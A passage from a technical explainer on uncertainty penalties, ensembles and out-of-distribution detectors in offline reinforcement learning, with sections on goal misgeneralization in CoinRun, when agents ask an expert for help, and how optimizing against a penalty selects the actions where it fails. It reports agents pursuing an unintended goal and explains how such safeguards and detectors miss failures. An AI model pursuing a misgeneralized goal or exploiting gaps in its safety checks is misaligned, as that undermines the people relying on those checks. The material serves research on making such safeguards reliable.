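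The infinite-width formula for neural networks gives a general version. Let $d_m$ be what remains of network $m$'s untrained output at the pairs that follow the recorded steps. Let $C$ be the matrix of coefficients that determine how much each recorded pair counts at each of those next pairs. Repeated bootstrapping combines them through $B = 1 + \gamma C + \gamma^2 C^2 + \dots$, and after many rounds the total penalties are

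$$\text{independent: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_m\big[(B\,d_m)^2\big]} \qquad\qquad \text{shared: } B\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_m\big[d_m^2\big]}$$

where the squares and roots apply to each entry separately. The independent version first carries each network's differences back through time and then measures their spread, which can't be negative. The shared version measures the spreads first and multiplies them by $B$, and some entries of $B$ may be negative, like the coefficient of $y_0$ in the straight-line example. If a pair has a spread of 0.1 and $B$ adds −0.45 times the spread of 1 at another pair, the shared penalty is −0.35, a bonus. With independent targets and unrelated differences, the penalty is 0.46.

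Ghasemipour and colleagues then looked for such bonuses in a toy simulation with linear value functions, states and actions of 30 numbers each, and random data from five episodes of five steps. Of 1,000 runs, 221 contained at least one state-action pair with a bonus, even after they excluded runs in which the values would have diverged anyway. This shows that the flaw can arise without an elaborate construction, but the frequency can't be carried over to real tasks because linear functions of 60 inputs fitted to 25 steps extrapolate wildly.

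Independent targets only guarantee that the penalty has the right sign. It can still be far too small to cover the error.

### Results in mazes

MSG, a method from Ghasemipour and colleagues, uses independent targets. Its most striking results came from AntMaze, a set of tasks where a simulated four-legged robot has to walk from one corner of a maze to the opposite one. The recordings show the robot walking along arbitrary paths, and the only reward is a 1 near the goal, so the agent has to join pieces of different recordings into a route.

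The table compares MSG with two methods that don't estimate uncertainty. CQL lowers the values of actions the policy is likely to choose, relative to the values of actions in the data, and IQL avoids evaluating actions outside the data during training.

| Maze | CQL | IQL | MSG, 4 networks | MSG, 64 networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, "play" data | 61.2 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 89.6 |
| Large, "play" data | 15.8 | 39.6 | 46.8 | 72.6 |
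| Large, "diverse" data | 14.9 | 47.5 | 58.2 | 71.4 |

With shared targets, the agents failed completely on the harder mazes, whether they used 4 or 64 networks. The two programs differed by only two lines of code, so this is good evidence that the choice of target matters.

It isn't direct evidence that bonuses caused the failures. The two formulas suggest another explanation, that a shared target can also be too pessimistic. Suppose each of 100 steps along a route adds an uncertainty of 0.02, unrelated to the uncertainty at the other steps. Ignoring discounting, the penalties with a shared target add up to 2, which is more than the reward for reaching the goal. With independent targets, positive and negative differences partly cancel, and the total spread is 0.2.

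On the simpler walking and running tasks, a shared target of the mean minus the standard deviation did worse than using no ensemble. A shared target of the minimum over 4 networks did as well as MSG, but with 64 networks its score dropped on 7 of 12 datasets. An and colleagues had found that scores rose with more networks on the two datasets where they varied the number. The effect of enlarging such an ensemble seems to depend on the dataset or on implementation details.

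For a new task, Ghasemipour and colleagues advise starting with a penalty of 4 or 8 standard deviations, or more. If the errors followed a bell curve and the spread were calibrated, an error above 4 standard deviations would occur less than once in 10,000 predictions. Such large penalties may mean that the raw spread is much smaller than the error, although the researchers chose them by score and not by how many errors they covered.

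### Cheaper ensembles

Training 64 separate Q-functions was about 11% as fast as training one. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried three designs that need less computation and had worked well for image classification and similar tasks. In a multi-head ensemble, the members share every layer except the last. A multi-input multi-output (MIMO) network takes several inputs at once and gives a prediction for each, so a single network acts as the ensemble. The members of a batch ensemble share large weight matrices, which each member rescales with its own small set of numbers.

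With 64 members, the multi-head version ran at 88% of the speed of a single network. On the walking and running tasks, the three low-compute designs were competitive, and batch ensembles did best. In the mazes, all three failed at most of the settings the researchers tried.

Shared layers are a plausible cause. They made the members of one robot's dynamics ensemble disagree very little. In a value ensemble, they also undermine the independent targets, because training one member toward its own target changes weights that the other members use.

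Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, are more optimistic about sharing parameters among ensemble members. Their members share weight matrices, which each member adjusts with two vectors of its own, much as in a batch ensemble. They claim that this quantifies uncertainty as well as a full ensemble while using little more computation than a single network, and they report state-of-the-art benchmark scores. But their training also makes recorded actions more likely and discourages the policy from settling on unrecorded ones, so the scores don't establish that the shared-weight ensemble estimates uncertainty as well as separate networks do.

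### When the ensemble needed a constraint

MSG includes an optional term, modelled on CQL, that raises the values of recorded actions and lowers those of the policy's actions. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that this term could be necessary when the dataset was narrow, such as one that contains only an expert's behaviour. Their explanation is that an ensemble predicts the values of unseen actions from the data it has, and can't do so accurately if the data contain no examples of worse actions. They found that the term could also be necessary in environments with chaotic dynamics, such as Hopper or the two-legged Walker2d, where a small deviation can make the robot fall.

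These exceptions are serious for a safeguard because the ensemble was not enough on its own in the cases where a cautious user would most want it to work. Recordings of careful experts contain few mistakes, and small deviations do the most harm in unstable systems.

The constraint also contributed to some of the good results. With 64 networks, the best setting included it in seven of the nine reported maze tasks, though often with a low weight. With four networks, the best setting included it in all nine. But too strong a constraint was usually worse than none, and the agent reached 72.6 in one of the large mazes with no constraint, so the ensemble was clearly responsible for much of the performance.

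### The edge-of-reach problem

Value disagreement can also help with the edge-of-reach problem, which made existing penalty methods fail when Sims and colleagues gave them the true dynamics. Under the true dynamics, every penalty is zero, so those methods become the same algorithm. The table compares one of them, MOBILE, with RAVL, the alternative Sims and colleagues proposed.

| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
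|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 107.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 103.5 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |

Giving MOBILE perfect dynamics reduced its score by more than 80% on five of the nine datasets. The losses were much smaller on HalfCheetah, where the score rose slightly on one dataset.

The failure comes from the values at the ends of short rollouts, which training never corrects. Suppose rollouts last five steps and some state D is at least five steps away from every recorded state. The training data includes the step into D from the previous state C, so the target for C is $r + \gamma Q(D,a')$, but it never includes a step out of D.

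An overestimate at D therefore raises the value of C. The same network computes both values, so raising C's value tends to raise D's, which raises the target for C again. If the estimate at D were always 2% above the one at C, with $\gamma = 0.99$, each round would multiply C's value by 1.0098. After 1,000 rounds, it would be about 17,000 times as large. In experiments by Sims and colleagues, values grew beyond $10^{10}$.

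They tested this explanation in a small environment where the agent moves a point around a plane. The task lasts 30 steps, but rollouts lasted only 10. The agent improved at first, then learned to ignore the reward and head for an arbitrary state at the edge of its reach. Supplying the correct values at only those edge states, 0.4% of the states in training, solved the problem completely.

RAVL drops the penalty for model uncertainty and trains several Q-functions towards their shared minimum, using EDAC's term to keep them different from each other. In the small environment, the Q-functions disagreed much more at the edge states than elsewhere. Value disagreement therefore worked for a specific purpose, detecting states whose values had received no training. The Q-functions used the kind of shared target that Ghasemipour and colleagues had criticized, so the flaw they found doesn't prevent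 such ensembles from working in every application.

Sims and colleagues think penalties for model uncertainty lowered the values of edge states by accident, because models are usually less certain far from the recorded states, where edge states also tend to lie. As evidence, they report that MOPO's penalty correlated with the variance of RAVL's value ensemble, with coefficients of 0.49 on a Hopper dataset, 0.43 on Walker2d and 0.27 on HalfCheetah. These moderate correlations are consistent with the explanation but don't prove it. The controlled experiment in the small environment is stronger evidence that the mechanism exists than that it contributed to past benchmark results.

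The rewards in the rollouts are also evidence that model errors are not the main problem. On a Walker2d dataset, the average reward per step was 3.96 in both the learned model and the true environment, and the two averages were close for the other two robots.

The collapse in the table identifies a cause of failure but doesn't predict what would happen in practice, where someone with a perfect model could run longer rollouts. Sims and colleagues also acknowledge that models for the main benchmarks are already highly accurate, which lets the edge-of-reach problem dominate. Where models are less accurate, a penalty for their errors may also be necessary. On a benchmark where the agent learns from images, they kept such a penalty alongside the value ensemble because it improved performance.

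### Longer rollouts without a penalty

Ni and colleagues instead lengthened the rollouts. Their agent, NEUBAY, has no uncertainty penalty and learns to adapt as it acts, as in their bandit example. The value at the start of an $H$-step rollout includes the value estimate at the end, multiplied by $\gamma^H$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an overestimate of 1,000 at the end adds 951 to the starting value if the rollout has 5 steps, 366 if it has 100 and less than 7 if it has 500.

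Long rollouts are only useful if the model stays accurate. NEUBAY uses 100 dynamics networks and normalizes the signals inside each one, which keeps the predicted states from growing without limit. It stops a rollout when the networks' predictions differ more than they do on any recorded step, and training continues from the estimated value at that point. Uncertainty therefore limits how far the agent relies on the model without penalizing uncertain actions.

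Stricter cut-offs made the results much worse. Stopping rollouts when disagreement reached the level that only 10% of recorded steps exceed lowered the average score on twelve walking and running datasets from 80.1 to 22.5, and the agent's value estimates became far too high. This fits the edge-of-reach explanation, because shorter rollouts made the agent rely more on bootstrapping, so uncorrected value estimates made up a larger part of each target.

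The table compares NEUBAY's average scores with those of the strongest conservative competitor. In the last two rows, the comparison is with the strongest one that uses a dynamics model.

| Benchmark | NEUBAY | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|
| D4RL walking and running, 12 datasets | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL walking and running, 9 datasets | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Object manipulation, 6 datasets | 21.1 | 28.1 |
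| AntMaze, 6 datasets | 28.8 | 64.9 |

Ni and colleagues call NEUBAY competitive overall. This is fair for the first benchmark, where NEUBAY matched most of the leading methods, but it was far behind in the mazes. It had the best average score on 7 of the 33 datasets, and 3 of those gains were statistically significant.

It was among the best methods on 5 of 7 datasets with moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage, where the recordings show little variety. MSG is a rather different method, but it also had trouble with narrow data, where its ensemble needed the constraint.

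Adding a penalty didn't always help. On the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero, even the lightest penalty reduced its average score from 43.2 to 5.0. Ni and colleagues nevertheless suggest restoring penalties in safety-critical applications.

### Replacing large ensembles with epinets

In *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chenreddy and Delage (2026) keep the pessimism of SAC-N but compute it differently. SAC-N takes the ensemble's lowest estimate for each action separately. Suppose one network values two actions at 10 and 4, and another values them at 4 and 10. SAC-N gives both actions a value of 4, although neither network values both at 4. Under either network's estimates, a policy that picks each action half the time is worth 7.

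ERSAC defines a set of plausible value combinations for all the actions in a state and evaluates the policy by the worst combination in the set. SAC-N corresponds to using a box-shaped set, which contains every mixture of low and high estimates. ERSAC can instead use an ellipsoid, which accounts for how the estimates for different actions vary together.

ERSAC can obtain this variation without a large ensemble by using an epinet, a design that Osband and colleagues introduced in 2023. A base network predicts the average value of each action. A small additional network takes the base network's internal features and a list of random numbers, and outputs an amount to add to the prediction. Drawing new random numbers gives a new set of values, much as switching to another ensemble member would. Part of the additional network stays fixed at random weights, much like a random prior function, to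 keep the predictions different where data are scarce. In the simplest version, a formula gives the spread without sampling.

The spread can disappear during training because all the random draws train towards the same target. Chenreddy and Delage note that the loss can be lowest when every draw gives the same prediction, and they recommend measures such as early stopping or a prior to prevent this. Their epinet also trains on targets with artificial noise that varies between draws, so the size of the spread depends partly on how much noise the designer adds. Like other ensembles with shared layers, the epinet misses whatever the base network's features fail to capture.

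ERSAC's advantage over SAC-N was largest when data were scarce. On LunarLander, a simulated landing task, ERSAC with epinets scored 97 with 1,000 recorded steps, while SAC-N scored 69. With 100,000 steps, epinets scored 106 or 107 and SAC-N scored 98. On CartPole, where the agent balances a pole, epinets scored 77 to 79 with 1,000 steps and SAC-N scored 76. On each of five Atari games, the simplest epinet version was among the top three methods.

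Chenreddy and Delage also varied how the policies that collected the data treated risk. They point out that even a large dataset leaves gaps if the policy that produced it systematically avoided some actions. For instance, an operator who always replaces a machine early records little about what happens when the machine runs too long.

One of their design choices shows how a higher score can conflict with caution. In their tabular tests, an ellipsoid that covered 90% of the ensemble's predictions scored better than one that covered all of them. They think the smaller set avoided too much pessimism by excluding outlying networks. But if one of those networks had been the only one to predict a real disaster, excluding it would have removed the warning.

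### What a score says about the estimate

A high score is evidence that the whole algorithm kept its value estimates from rising too high on that dataset. If the same algorithm does much worse without the penalty, the penalty probably lowers some values that were too high. There is such evidence for value ensembles from the large mazes, where algorithms with a small ensemble or none do worse, and from the experiments with RAVL.

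But the size of the penalty could still be wrong. With the true dynamics, there were no model errors, so the correct penalty for them was zero, yet the Hopper agent scored only 6.1. A similar agent reached 112.6 using a learned model, helped by a penalty that only partly tracked the model's errors. A method that scores higher than another therefore doesn't necessarily have better uncertainty estimates.

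The scores also benefit from tuning that a cautious offline user can't do. Ghasemipour and colleagues reported the best settings for each task, and Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per dataset in the real environment.

A more direct test is to compare the penalized value of a state-action pair with the return the policy obtains from it. If the penalized value is 80 and the policy collects 30, the penalty was 50 points too small, however well the policy scores on average. In a simulator, researchers can also run this test from pairs that are not in the recorded data, including those the policy learned to avoid.

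## The difference between an unfamiliar situation and a wrong prediction

An action can differ from those in the training data in several ways, and some of these differences have little to do with whether the prediction is wrong. Even so, researchers often describe an uncertainty penalty as a penalty on actions that differ from the data, which they call out-of-distribution (OOD) actions.

### Four things a detector might look for

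The table distinguishes four properties of a situation, using examples with a warehouse robot. Each example has only one of the four properties.

| Property | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | The process that produced the data seldom produces this input | The robot reached its top speed twice in a million recorded steps. It now reaches that speed again, and its model predicts the result correctly. |
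| Distant | No recorded input is close, on some chosen scale | Because of sensor noise, a new image of an ordinary aisle differs in thousands of pixels from every recorded image. |
| Mispredicted | The model's prediction is wrong | The robot crosses an oily patch every day, but its network smooths over the patch and predicts normal grip. |
| Wrong goal | The agent pursues something its users don't want here | The robot learned to clear boxes from a walkway, which the staff have now started using for storage. |

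Rare inputs are usually also far from ordinary ones when an input is two or three numbers, but not when it is a hundred. Suppose an input consists of 100 independent numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Two ordinary inputs are then typically about 14 apart. The input whose numbers are all exactly average is only about 10 from a typical input, yet in practice nothing like it ever occurs. It also has the highest probability density, so a detector that flags low density would miss it.

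A prediction about a familiar situation can also be wrong because it depends on what the agent does later. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (2025) uses a grid world with four coloured doors, where the agent must open the door of a given colour. The dataset contains most combinations of grid and colour, but the recorded behaviour varies in skill. An agent that tries to improve on this behaviour will depart from the recorded actions later in the episode, so the value of even a familiar starting position is uncertain. The agent can reject tasks at the start, and the paper notes that uncertainty about the current step alone isn't enough to reject the right ones.

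Some work treats unfamiliarity and prediction error as nearly interchangeable. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) uses the variance of a value ensemble to certify that a situation is out-of-distribution, on the grounds that this variance exactly equals the squared prediction error. But the variance leaves out any error the ensemble members share. The paper also acknowledges that variance alone doesn't distinguish noise from a real change in the environment.

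### A new state that the model predicts correctly

Suppose a robot has only driven on the ground floor of a building, but its dynamics model perfectly predicts how it will move on the floor above. Should a cautious robot be penalized for going upstairs?

The theory behind MOPO suggests that an agent shouldn't be penalized for an unfamiliar action if the model predicts its outcome correctly. The penalty has to be at least as large as the model's error, which is zero in this case, so any penalty above zero just makes the agent miss out on reward. Lu and colleagues made a similar point about state-action pairs that are far from the data but well predicted.

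*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) builds this argument into an algorithm called DOSER. When the policy selects an OOD action, a dynamics model predicts the next state. DOSER classifies the action as beneficial if that state resembles the recorded states and its estimated value is at least as high as that of the state the best familiar action would lead to. It classifies all other OOD actions as detrimental. Training pushes the value of a detrimental action towards the lowest value possible in the task and gives a beneficial action a bonus based on the difference between the two states' estimated values.

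This is less wasteful than penalizing every unfamiliar action, but it relies on the dynamics model's predictions for actions that weren't in its training data. If the model wrongly predicts that a robot will clear a gap and land on familiar ground, DOSER could classify the jump as beneficial and reward it, because checking the predicted next state can't reveal that the robot won't reach it.

The main argument for a penalty is that the agent has no way to know its predictions are correct upstairs.

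Even if an agent correctly predicts what will happen, it may not know whether the outcome is good. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a coffee-making robot that trained only on uncluttered surfaces and now finds a vase in its way. Its model may predict perfectly that the vase will fall and break. But the training data contain no vases, so they are equally consistent with the breakage being good, bad or neutral.

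Whether to penalize unfamiliar actions therefore depends on where the reward comes from. If engineers have specified the reward completely and have independent reasons to trust the model in unfamiliar states, the penalty restricts the agent needlessly. If the agent learned its reward or value estimates from the same data as the model, an unfamiliar state is a reason to doubt those estimates, even when the model predicts movement accurately.

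### CoinRun with the coin moved

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level, gets past obstacles and enemies, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right end. When they moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles and enemies competently. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

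Nothing in the training levels distinguished "get the coin" from "go right". Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of them greatly reduced the problem. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of a level coped with coins anywhere in it. Without such levels, little in training would make an ensemble's members disagree. They can all learn to go right, which Langosco and colleagues think is the easier goal to learn, in which case they agree on running past the coin.

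*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent could recognize the changed levels and ask for help. The researchers trained one agent with the coin at the right end and an expert agent with the coin in random places. At each step, the first agent could act or let the expert choose the action. The researchers compared rules for when to ask on 1,000 levels, at equal rates of asking.

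Five of the rules used the agent's confidence. One of them asked for help when the probability of the agent's preferred action fell below a threshold. Trinh and colleagues also tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point and scores a new input by its distance from that point. They compared all of these rules to one that asked for help at random, with the same probability at every step.

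All the rules did better than never asking, but random asking clearly beat the five confidence rules and did about as well as Deep SVDD. The agents with confidence rules asked most often at the right-hand wall, after they had passed the coin. Their overall confidence also barely changed between the training levels and the new ones. With a threshold that 20% of training steps fell below, they asked on close to 20% of steps on the new levels.

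Plaut describes an unpublished 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues that added an ensemble. The expert now kept control for the rest of the level once the agent had asked for help, and a new random baseline decided only at the start of each level whether to ask. The ensemble and Deep SVDD did no better than this baseline. The two best rules were a threshold on the probability of the preferred action and the old random baseline, which asked with a fixed probability at every step.

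The confidence threshold did worse than one random rule in 2024 and better than a different one in 2026. The permanent handover may explain part of the improvement, because an expert who takes over at the wall can go back for the coin. Asking at random on every step also works better than it sounds, because the agent then asks mostly in levels that are taking too long. With a 1% chance per step, it has asked in 39% of levels that reach 50 steps and in 95% of those that reach 300.

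Neither rule needs to detect the coin. Plaut notes that the fixed probability works only because reaching the wall is harmless in CoinRun, and suggests a version in which the agent dies at the wall. The differences between rules were also small. The chart of results covers average returns from about 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, and even an agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand over control to an expert in 19 environments, including other games and simulated robot manipulation. No method was consistently best, and all performed much worse than the best possible rule. To choose settings without access to the test environment, they trained a deliberately weakened agent on fewer tasks and had the normal agent take the expert's role. This validation method worked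 well, so they attribute the gap in performance to the simple class of rules the methods considered.

Low confidence can also be a false alarm. Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023) note in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions* that several actions may be equally good in a familiar state. If five of ten agents go left around an obstacle and five go right, their disagreement looks like uncertainty even though both routes are safe. Eilers and colleagues subtract the disagreement in the most similar familiar state, so that only the additional disagreement counts. This requires a way to measure similarity between states.

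### Feature collapse

To find out how much better the asking rules could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly on the levels with moved coins, which a real user couldn't do. Both far outperformed all the other rules. One received the game's images and asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the first agent's internal features and asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were.

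Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. The evidence is only suggestive, because the second rule could have ignored information about the coin once asking near ledges worked well enough.

Their explanation fits a more general problem called feature collapse, which van Amersfoort and colleagues described in 2020. A network's early layers turn an input into features, and training only pushes these features to keep the information the task needs, so two very different inputs can produce the same features. Suppose a CoinRun agent's features record only the distances to the next obstacle and to the right-hand wall. Moving the coin changes neither distance, so anything calculated from these features stays the same, including an anomaly score or the disagreement within an ensemble that shares them.

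As a remedy, van Amersfoort and colleagues penalized a network during training if its output was insensitive to changes in the input. But discarding information is also how a network generalizes. An agent that ignores background colour can play on any background, whereas if its features preserve every visible difference, each new background looks unfamiliar.

### Why an exact Bayesian network may not flag distant inputs

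D'Angelo and Henning argued in 2021 that even exact Bayesian inference may not detect inputs far from the training data, so crude approximations may not fully explain these failures. The posterior describes uncertainty about the function and doesn't estimate which inputs are common.

A one-number model makes this concrete. Suppose the prior assumes that the outcome is $wx$, where the unknown slope $w$ has a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and variance 1. The data consist of 100 measurements at $x=10$, with noise of standard deviation 1. The exact posterior variance of the prediction at $x$ is

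$$\frac{x^2}{1+100\cdot 10^2}$$

The standard deviation is about 0.1 at $x=10$, where all the data are, and 0.12 at $x=12$. At $x=1$, much further from the data, it is only 0.01. That small value is correct if the outcome is proportional to $x$, because the measurements determine the slope precisely. If the outcome isn't proportional to $x$, the small uncertainty at $x=1$ is unjustified.

For very wide Bayesian networks, the prior corresponds to a kernel, a formula for how strongly the outcomes at two inputs should be related. With some kernels, this relationship weakens with distance, so uncertainty rises away from the data. D'Angelo and Henning showed that the kernels of common network architectures need not behave this way. They also noted that detecting unfamiliar inputs can conflict with generalizing, because a prior that supports confident predictions far from the data can't also produce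 high uncertainty at every distant input.

### Detectors that measure distance or density

Several methods try to measure unfamiliarity more directly. Each depends on an assumption about which differences matter.

SNGP (Liu et al., 2020) is a distance-aware network. It limits how much its layers can shrink the distance between two inputs, and its last layer approximates a Gaussian process whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data in feature space. Many of its layers add a correction to their input. If two inputs are a distance $d$ apart and their corrections differ by at most $cd$, with $c$ below 1, then the outputs are at least $(1-c)d$ apart. These layers therefore cannot map different inputs to the same features, but the guarantee weakens with depth. With $c=0.5$ and ten such layers, the guaranteed distance is only about a thousandth of the original.

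SNGP also assumes that distance between inputs is meaningful. Trinh and colleagues suggest that Deep SVDD struggled with raw images because the coin takes up few pixels. If an image has 4,096 pixels and the coin covers 16, moving the coin changes at most 32 pixels, while a new background could change thousands.

SUMO, a 2024 method for offline reinforcement learning, penalizes an imagined transition (a state, an action and the predicted next state) more the farther it is from its nearest neighbours in the dataset. This avoids training a separate uncertainty network, but the distance depends on the scale of each variable. Recording a robot's height in millimetres instead of metres turns a difference of 0.01 into 10, which could outweigh the differences in every other variable.

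Random network distillation (Burda et al., 2018) is closely related to the method that averages copying errors over many random functions, but usually measures novelty by the error in copying a single random network. It assumes that the copy is accurate only near the training data. If the copying network generalizes well to an unfamiliar action, the error there will be small.

DOSER uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from data. To score an action $a$ in state $s$, it adds noise of size $\sigma$ and measures how far the restored action is from the original:

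$$\mathcal{E}(s,a)=\big\lVert a-D(a+\sigma\varepsilon,\,\sigma,\,s)\big\rVert$$

Here $D$ is the denoising network and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. DOSER flags an action if its error exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data. A second diffusion model scores states in the same way.

Wang and colleagues emphasize that this works when the recorded actions form separate groups. Suppose drivers always avoid an obstacle by steering left (−1) or right (1), equally often. A single bell curve fitted to these actions peaks at 0, which would steer the car straight into the obstacle. With noise of 0.3, an ideal denoiser would restore the action 1 almost exactly but move the action 0 by about 0.85 on average, towards one of the recorded actions.

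However, the ranking depends on the noise level. With noise of 3, the noisy action contains little information about the original, so the ideal denoiser returns something near the overall average of 0. The average error is about 0.9 for the recorded action 1 and 0.25 for steering into the obstacle, which reverses the ranking. Wang and colleagues draw noise levels at random and recommend using several, which makes the score less dependent on any one level. The method still relies on the levels that rank actions correctly outweighing the others.

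Plaut leaves open whether standard OOD detectors amount to measuring distance on a suitable scale. He gives the example of spots on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer rose abruptly above 3 mm, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm would have to be far apart on that scale, though their sizes are almost equal. Choosing such a scale requires knowing where the outcome changes, and the agent doesn't know this for unrecorded actions.

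### How the definition changes a detector's safety benefit

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) showed in *Can you trust your Agent?* that the same detectors can look excellent or poor depending on what they are supposed to find. The strictest definition of "unknown" they consider covers everything absent from training, which allows strong guarantees but no generalization. They also list seven definitions based on similarity, from distance between single states to similarity in meaning, expected reward or task.

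After training, a simulated robot arm picked up a box and moved it to a target in 99 of 100 episodes. The arm then ran 100 episodes with each variation of the box or its starting position. An episode counted as dangerous if the arm dropped the box from more than 10 cm.

Three detectors separated steps in changed environments from ordinary steps with average AUCs of 0.89 to 0.90. The first measured the distance from the current state to the nearest training state. The second predicted a sequence of states and measured the error. The third compared each next state with a dynamics model's prediction.

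Haider and colleagues then asked whether the alarm came early enough that stopping the arm would prevent a dangerous drop. They set the alarm threshold so that 99% of ordinary steps fell below it. The table gives the results for the detector that used a dynamics model. A false alarm here is an alarm in an episode without a dangerous drop.

| Change | Dangerous episodes out of 100 | AUC for detecting the change | Dangerous episodes caught in time | Safe episodes with a false alarm |
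|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigger box | 52 | 0.99 | 98% | 98% |
| Heavier box | 30 | 0.78 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of box | 36 | 0.98 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the table's edge | 12 | 0.77 | 75% | 52% |
| Moving box | 68 | 0.98 | 29% | 100% |

On average across the five changes, the detectors caught 52% to 65% of dangerous episodes in time and raised false alarms in 81% to 85% of safe ones. The contrast was clearest with the moving box, where the detector recognized the change almost perfectly but usually raised the alarm too late. Part of the difficulty was the response, since stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 dangerous episodes.

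Most of the false alarms correctly signaled that something had changed. The harm they would do depends on what the robot would otherwise have achieved. With the bigger box, it completed the task in only 14 of 100 episodes, so stopping it would have lost little. It succeeded in 89 when the box was near the edge, so a false alarm in half of the safe episodes would have interrupted a lot of useful work. The threshold is also less strict than it sounds, because even a 1% chance of an alarm at each step makes an alarm much more likely over a whole episode.

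The best detector depended on what had changed. When the box started near the table's edge, the nearest-neighbour detector caught 92% of dangerous episodes in time, compared with 75% for the dynamics model. When the box was heavier, the nearest-neighbour detector caught only 10%, compared with 43% for the dynamics model. An extreme starting position is far from the training states, whereas a heavy box can look just like a light one until the arm tries to lift it.

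The dynamics-model detector also had an advantage over a penalty because it measured the error after the robot had acted, by comparing each prediction with the state that followed. A penalty requires estimating that error before the agent chooses the action.

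## What happens when the agent optimizes against the uncertainty estimate

The agent takes the action with the highest value after the uncertainty penalty is subtracted, so an uncertainty estimate can be accurate for almost every action and still be wrong for the one the agent takes.

### The selection argument

The agent will take an action on which the penalty failed, however rare such actions are, if three conditions hold. First, the uncertainty estimate is too small for some actions. Second, the predicted value of some of these actions is so far above the true value that they outscore every good action. Third, the agent compares enough actions to find one of these overestimated actions.

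Suppose an agent correctly predicts that a familiar action is worth 10. It can also choose from 10,000 unfamiliar actions, each with a predicted value of 20 and a true value of −50. For 9,990 of them, the penalty equals the prediction error of 70, which lowers their score to −50. For the other ten, the penalty is zero, so they still score 20 and the agent takes one of them. The agent ends up with −50, as it would have with no penalty, even though the penalty corrected 99.9% of the overestimates. The result would be the same if the penalty were zero for only one unfamiliar action.

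An uncertainty estimate can be well calibrated on average and still fail in this way. Across the 10,000 unfamiliar actions, the average penalty is 69.93 and the average error is 70. Adding 0.07 to each of the 9,990 correct penalties would make the averages match without changing the agent's choice, because the average counts all the actions equally and the agent picks only one. Checking calibration on the actions the agent chooses would reveal the failure. But nobody knows which actions those are until the agent has optimized against the estimate, and an offline dataset may not contain their outcomes.

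### The optimizer's curse

Selection causes errors even when every estimate is right on average, as in the earlier example of ten actions that were each worth 5. More generally, suppose $n$ actions all have the true value $v$, and the estimate for action $i$ is $v+e_i$. The errors $e_i$ are independent, with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, $v+\max_i e_i$. The largest error is never smaller than $e_1$ and is sometimes larger, so

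$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i e_i\big] \;>\; \mathbb{E}[e_1] \;=\; 0$$

The chosen action is therefore worth less, on average, than its estimate. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It gets worse with more actions: if one error stays below $t$ with probability $F(t)$, all $n$ of them do so with probability $F(t)^n$, which shrinks as $n$ grows. For errors that follow a bell curve, the average overestimate is:

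| Actions compared | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the highest estimate | 2.5σ | 3.2σ | 3.9σ | 4.9σ |

Suppose the agent has a perfectly calibrated uncertainty estimate, equal to $\sigma$ for every action. With $\lambda=2$, when the agent compares 10,000 actions, the penalized value of the one it chooses is still too high by $1.9\sigma$ on average. With $\lambda=4$, the lower of the two starting values that Ghasemipour and colleagues suggest, the penalty is larger than the average overestimate of the chosen action's value when the agent compares 10,000 actions, but not when it compares a million.

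In this example, the curse does no harm because all the actions are equally good. When true values differ, picking the highest estimate usually helps. If true values and errors follow bell curves with the same standard deviation, the highest of 100 estimates is about 3.5 of those standard deviations above the mean. That action's true value is about 1.8 above the mean, so about half of its apparent advantage is real.

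The curse is more dangerous when bad actions have larger errors than good ones. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, simulate a choice between three options in which the worst option also has the noisiest estimate. They drew 1,000 sets of estimates and derived two policies from each set. The policy that ignored the noise did worse than choosing at random 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for the policy that took the variances into account.

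This is a good case for using uncertainty, but the proof behind it assumes that the errors are independent bell curves with mean zero and that the agent knows their variances. Without the last assumption, the method can magnify a mistake. In one version, the best policy multiplies an option's starting probability by

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat R}{\beta\sigma^2}\Big)$$

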